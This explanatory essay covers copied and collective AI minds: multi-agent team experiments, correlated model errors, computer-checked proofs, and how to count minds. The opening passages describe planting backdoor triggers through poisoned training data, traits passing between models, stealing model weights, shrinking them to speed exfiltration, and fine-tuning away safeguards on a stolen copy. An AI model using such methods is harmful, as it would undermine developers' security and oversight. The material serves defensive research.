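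Attackers can plant flaws in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for every model size tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but if an attacker planted a more harmful response, every copy of the model would have the same flaw.

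Flaws can also pass between related models in ways that are hard to see. In another 2025 study, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The training raised the share of times the second model named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. The effect generally failed when the two models came from different base models, so the similarity that lets copies share what they learn can also spread unintended traits.

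The same uniformity makes repairs easy. Once engineers have fixed one copy, they can replace all the others the same day, whereas a hospital that finds a better surgical technique has to retrain every surgeon. Whether copying makes a population of minds safer or more dangerous therefore depends largely on how quickly somebody notices a flaw and how much harm it does before then.

Theft of a digital model is harder to reverse than the loss of an employee to a rival. When a rival hires a company's best engineer, the company knows she has gone, and the rival cannot copy her. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and the thief can run as many instances as their hardware allows. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta had no way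 of getting every copy back.

Someone who steals a digital mind can also use the copy to practice attacks on other instances of it. They can try thousands of tricks in private, restoring the same saved state after each failure, and then use a successful one on the instances guarding a bank. They can also fine-tune the copy to remove its safeguards. If the stolen mind is an emulated person, they can interrogate the copy without the original finding out.

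A model's size offers some protection against theft, because a thief has to get the whole file of weights out. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If such a limit were ten million bits per second, sending out two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief who first rounded the weights to 4 bits each could cut this to less than five days and still have a model that works almost as well.

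## Groups made of digital minds

Most copies of an AI model work separately, each for a different customer. If many of them work together on one problem, they form a group that is both digital and collective. Such a group could be superintelligent even if none of its members is.

### From human-level systems to a superintelligent group

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and coordination among many AGIs. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a follow-up essay, still lists coordination as a separate pathway. This pathway does not require any individual AGI to be smarter than an ordinary person. A research institute can solve problems that no single polymath could, and a fully automated corporation might do the same on a much larger scale.

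This pathway might still work even if individual AI systems stop improving. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that models trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. For example, a model trained entirely on texts from before Isaac Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. They suggest that even if such a limit kept each instance near the human level, a group of instances could still far exceed that level. That seems right for problems that need a lot of work, but it is less clear for problems that need a new concept, because the group would have to get the concept in some other way if no member could form it.

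One system could direct the group by gathering information, making a plan and assigning tasks. Human organisations can do this only to a limited extent, because leaders cannot take in everything their staff know. An AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. If each agent writes a 500-token report and a manager can hold a million tokens in its working memory, the manager could read 2,000 reports at once. One layer of managers between the executive and the workers would then be enough for four million workers. Current models use very long texts less reliably than short ones, so the practical number would be lower.

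The group could also work as a market, in which nobody makes an overall plan. An agent would announce a job, and other agents would bid for it. The winner might split the job and auction off the parts. Prices would show which skills were scarce, and successful agents could buy more computing power. Genewein and colleagues think a very fast economy of this kind might solve problems that no participant understands, though they add that researchers understand such emergent abilities poorly. Markets are most useful when the participants differ, because identical copies would make similar bids and gain little from trading. Agents with different owners may have no other way to cooperate.

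Genewein and colleagues set their bar for ASI above large groups of experts, which helps avoid disputes over how to count digital minds. If the bar were the best individual, a company with 10,000 mediocre instances could claim to have a superintelligence by counting them as one system, and a critic could reject the claim by counting them separately. With the higher bar, both would compare everything the system can produce with the best that people could produce, alone or in a group of the ideal size. However, the bar doesn't limit hardware, so a system could meet it by using the electricity of a whole continent.

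### Limits that digital groups escape

Human groups need years to train new members. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install more chips.

An operator can also have one instance read a project's background, then start a thousand copies from that instance's saved state, so the group does most of that reading only once.

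Divergent aims are less of a problem too, because copies do not have careers to protect or families to support. But instances with the same weights can still have opposing aims. If a buyer and a seller each use an instance of the same model to negotiate, one will try to lower the price and the other to raise it. Their aims come partly from their instructions, so a badly run digital company could give its departments conflicting aims, as human companies sometimes do.

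Digital agents communicate faster than people, but they do not yet use most of the speed their hardware offers. They usually send each other text, which at 100 tokens per second uses about a billionth of the capacity of a fast data-centre link. Even so, one agent can brief thousands of others almost as quickly as it can brief one.

### Limits that remain

Some work cannot be divided, so Amdahl's law limits groups of copied digital minds as much as groups of people. Checking work is also difficult, and tasks with more steps need more of it.

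Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give the example of an agent that buys supplies. It has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and verify the delivery. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9^6, or 53%. At 80% per step, it is 26%. Ding and Wang focus mainly on unreliable websites and other software, but the same arithmetic applies when agents pass work to one another.

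The calculation assumes that nobody retries a failed step. If a checker caught every failure and allowed one retry, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94% of the time. Good checking therefore matters more for long tasks than having many agents. Checking is easy when a computer can test the answer, but it may be almost as hard as the original work when the answer is a business strategy or a theory of history.

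### Superorganisms and societies

Carl Shulman made the main argument for very tightly unified groups in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that competition among emulated people would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that cares more about the group's aims than its own survival will accept deletion when another copy could use the hardware better. The group can also keep restoring its members from a saved state in which they were loyal and productive, so they have little time to develop other aims. Such a group would spend less than a human company on guarding against theft, laziness and betrayal.

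Copies of an ordinary person might not behave like this. Two copies of someone who badly wants to live would be rivals if there were only enough hardware to run one. But Shulman's argument does not depend on every person's copies cooperating. If employers can choose among many emulated people, a few people whose copies cooperate very well could do most of the work. He thought such groups might make global coordination problems easier to solve, but might also be more likely to override human values.

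The contrary view is that groups are intelligent because their members differ. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model can. They compare this with earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms, which they describe as highly social. Neely (2026) quotes in *Agent networks* their claim that the intelligence of these networks will be in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents. On this view, a well-organised system of weaker models can often outperform a stronger model alone.

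*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the vision of a single, titanic mind almost certainly wrong. It cites findings that advanced models simulate conversations between several points of view while they reason, and that this makes them more accurate. These findings support the idea that disagreement helps thinking, but they also suggest that one model can supply the disagreement, which weakens the case for building a society of different models.

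Multicellular life also supports Shulman's position more than his opponents'. Nearly all the cells in a body are genetic copies of one fertilised egg. They cooperate closely partly because they have the same genes, and they specialise because different genes are active in the liver and the eye. Copies of a model could similarly have the same weights but specialise through their instructions and what they have read. A group of copies could divide its work well, but its members would share any flaw in the weights.

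### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and type of organisation. Single agents and teams got the same tools, prompts and total computation, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent had to itself.

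There were four types of team. In independent teams, the members worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the members debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between members.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Success of best type of team | Change with best type | Change with worst type |
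|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

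The teams' average result was 0.3% worse than a single agent's. They did best at financial analysis, where one member could study the news, another could read company filings and a third could look at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the item. Some teams had one member look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every member could already see, and only the third member did anything useful.

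Teams of agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 15 of 16 model-task combinations in the software and computer-command tests. But six sets of tasks are too few to establish a general threshold, and the statistical evidence weakened when Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same set. If the rule holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people may give them harder ones.

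Larger teams also spent much more effort on coordination. Across the different types, the number of turns T that a team of n agents took was roughly

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Doubling a large team therefore multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. One agent needed about 7 turns, and the formula predicts 157 for a team of ten. If the formula held for a million agents, each would need about 60,000 turns to do a job that one agent could do alone in seven. The largest teams tested had nine members, so the formula is not reliable at that scale, but it suggests that a very large group can work only if most of its members never talk to each other.

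Coordinators were good at containing mistakes. By a measure of the extra work that errors caused, independent teams multiplied errors about 17 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by no more than about 30%.

The fixed token budget may make teams look worse than they would in practice. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, only a few pages of text, and a company with an important problem can give every agent far more. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The two results are compatible, since teams may outperform a single agent only when the token budget is large.

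*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a test of agent teams that built software applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising with team size, so eight is not necessarily the cheapest size. Token counts also don't measure whether the larger teams built better software.

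### Paying for time

A team of agents that wastes tokens may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite several studies of this trade-off between time and total cost, including a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord. How much extra agents speed up the work relative to what they cost depends on how far the task can be divided and how the group is organised.

Suppose a job takes one agent 1,000 hours, of which 950 can be divided among a team, and each team member first spends two hours reading about the project. With n agents, the job takes 52 + 950/n hours and uses 1,000 + 2n agent-hours. A hundred agents finish in 61.5 hours and use 1,200 agent-hours. A thousand agents finish in about 53 hours and use 3,000 agent-hours, which is two and a half times as many for a 14% reduction in time. If the operator copies one agent that has already done the reading, the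 team avoids most of the extra agent-hours, but the job still takes at least 52 hours.

Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*. He thinks that more agents mostly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He accepts that there are few experiments and that better ways of dividing problems could change the picture. The benefit also depends on which problems people choose. A million agents could search for a useful drug among a million candidates very efficiently, even if they were no better than one agent at inventing a theory.

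### Errors that copies share

A group can correct its members' mistakes by voting, but only if the members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are often similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. In another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel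 and colleagues, errors also became more similar as models improved, and models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

These results support the warning that a group of copies will have blind spots, but they also show that a group of different models may have many of the same blind spots. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web tasks. The centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while the decentralised teams did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members.

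Shared errors limit a group of copies as they do a group of people. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million copies' estimates is only as accurate as the average of two independent judges' estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, it is as accurate as the average of ten. Operators can lower the correlation by giving copies different evidence or telling them to use different methods, but this does not remove errors that come from the weights. The group needs another check for those errors, such as an experiment or a program that tests the answer.

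### Two long proofs

Mathematics has such a check. People or AI systems can formalise a proof, which means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a small, well-tested program can verify it. This used to be extremely slow because published proofs leave out many steps that experts find obvious.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under one researcher, the company explained that November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on the last gap. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalise a proof, with five years of funding.

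A month later, the company Axiom Math announced an even longer formalisation, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Many mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, and it runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalised it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

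Formalising mathematics suits digital groups unusually well. A long proof is made of many smaller results, and an agent can use one before another agent has proved it, as long as they all agree on its exact statement. Agents can therefore work on hundreds of interdependent steps at the same time. They do not have to trust each other, because the proof checker rejects faulty work whoever wrote it. The checker also does not have the blind spots that come from the agents' weights. People still have to make sure that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend.

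An earlier project gives some idea of how much faster the agents were. In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier and his colleagues finished formalising one part of the classification, a proof of about 255 pages. If all 15 people credited on the paper had worked on it full-time, that would be 90 person-years. At the same rate, 15,000 pages would take about 5,300 person-years. The 20,000 experts used earlier to illustrate the bar for ASI could do that in about three months if they divided the work perfectly, but in practice they could not divide it that well.

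By this rough estimate, a few dozen agents beat an idealised group of 20,000 people with older tools. The estimate probably exaggerates the work that people would need, since Gonthier's team also had to build methods that later pages could reuse. Both groups of agents also had a human proof to follow. These projects show that digital groups can already coordinate very large amounts of work when a computer can check each part. They are much weaker evidence about problems that have no known plan or reliable test.

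### One mind or a million

If a million copies of a digital mind start in the same state and receive exactly the same inputs and random numbers, they will all think the same thoughts. An operator could switch off all but one without losing any ability, so they count as one mind when measuring intelligence. Whether they have a million times as much experience, if they have any, is a separate question. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in identical states would have two experiences, not one.

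Copies that do different work and regularly share what they learn are a harder case. Genewein and colleagues imagine future "super-collectives" of very similar agents that continuously share knowledge, and compare them to the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek*.

Shared memory is one possible test of whether such a collective is a single mind. The test seems to require that what one copy learns affects the other copies' thinking without their having to ask for it. Copies that can all immediately use a customer's name that one of them learned seem more like parts of one mind than like colleagues, but thousands of employees can also look up the name in a company database, and nobody thinks this makes them one person. Kim and colleagues mention that future agents might share their internal activity directly instead of writing messages, which would bring them much closer to passing this test.

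Shared aims are a worse test. Workers on strike may all want the same pay rise and still be many people, while one person can want both to finish a report and to go to bed. We can tell from a group's aims whether its members will work together, and perhaps whether it is an agent in List's sense, but not how many minds it contains.

Whether copies can disagree is a better test of whether they are one mind or several. One copy might see strong evidence that a bridge is safe while another sees strong evidence that it is not. If the first starts to drive across and the second refuses, they are acting as two minds. If the system combines the evidence and reaches one view before either copy acts, they are acting as one. The answer could change from minute to minute, depending on how often the copies exchange information and how much they can do in between.

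Human brains do not pass these tests perfectly either. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In experiments, when an object's name appeared on the left, some of these patients said they had seen nothing but could still pick out the object with their left hand. In everyday life, each patient mostly behaved like one person. The philosopher Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that such a patient had no whole number of minds.

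Even an ordinary mind may be a kind of group. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1986 that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think. Bratton and colleagues similarly write that an AI agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it temporarily combines models, memories and tools. If they are right, something with many parts can still be one mind, depending on how closely the parts work together.

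People can choose a way of counting digital minds that suits their purpose, even if no single count is correct. A million copies working on separate tasks do the work of a million workers. If the same copies vote on a question and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent voters. A court deciding who is responsible for their joint actions might treat them as one organisation.

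The copies in a perfectly unified group would agree at once and never work against each other, but none of them could notice a mistake that the others had missed. For the group to catch its own errors, an operator would have to keep some copies apart, give them different evidence and let them disagree for a while before combining their views.
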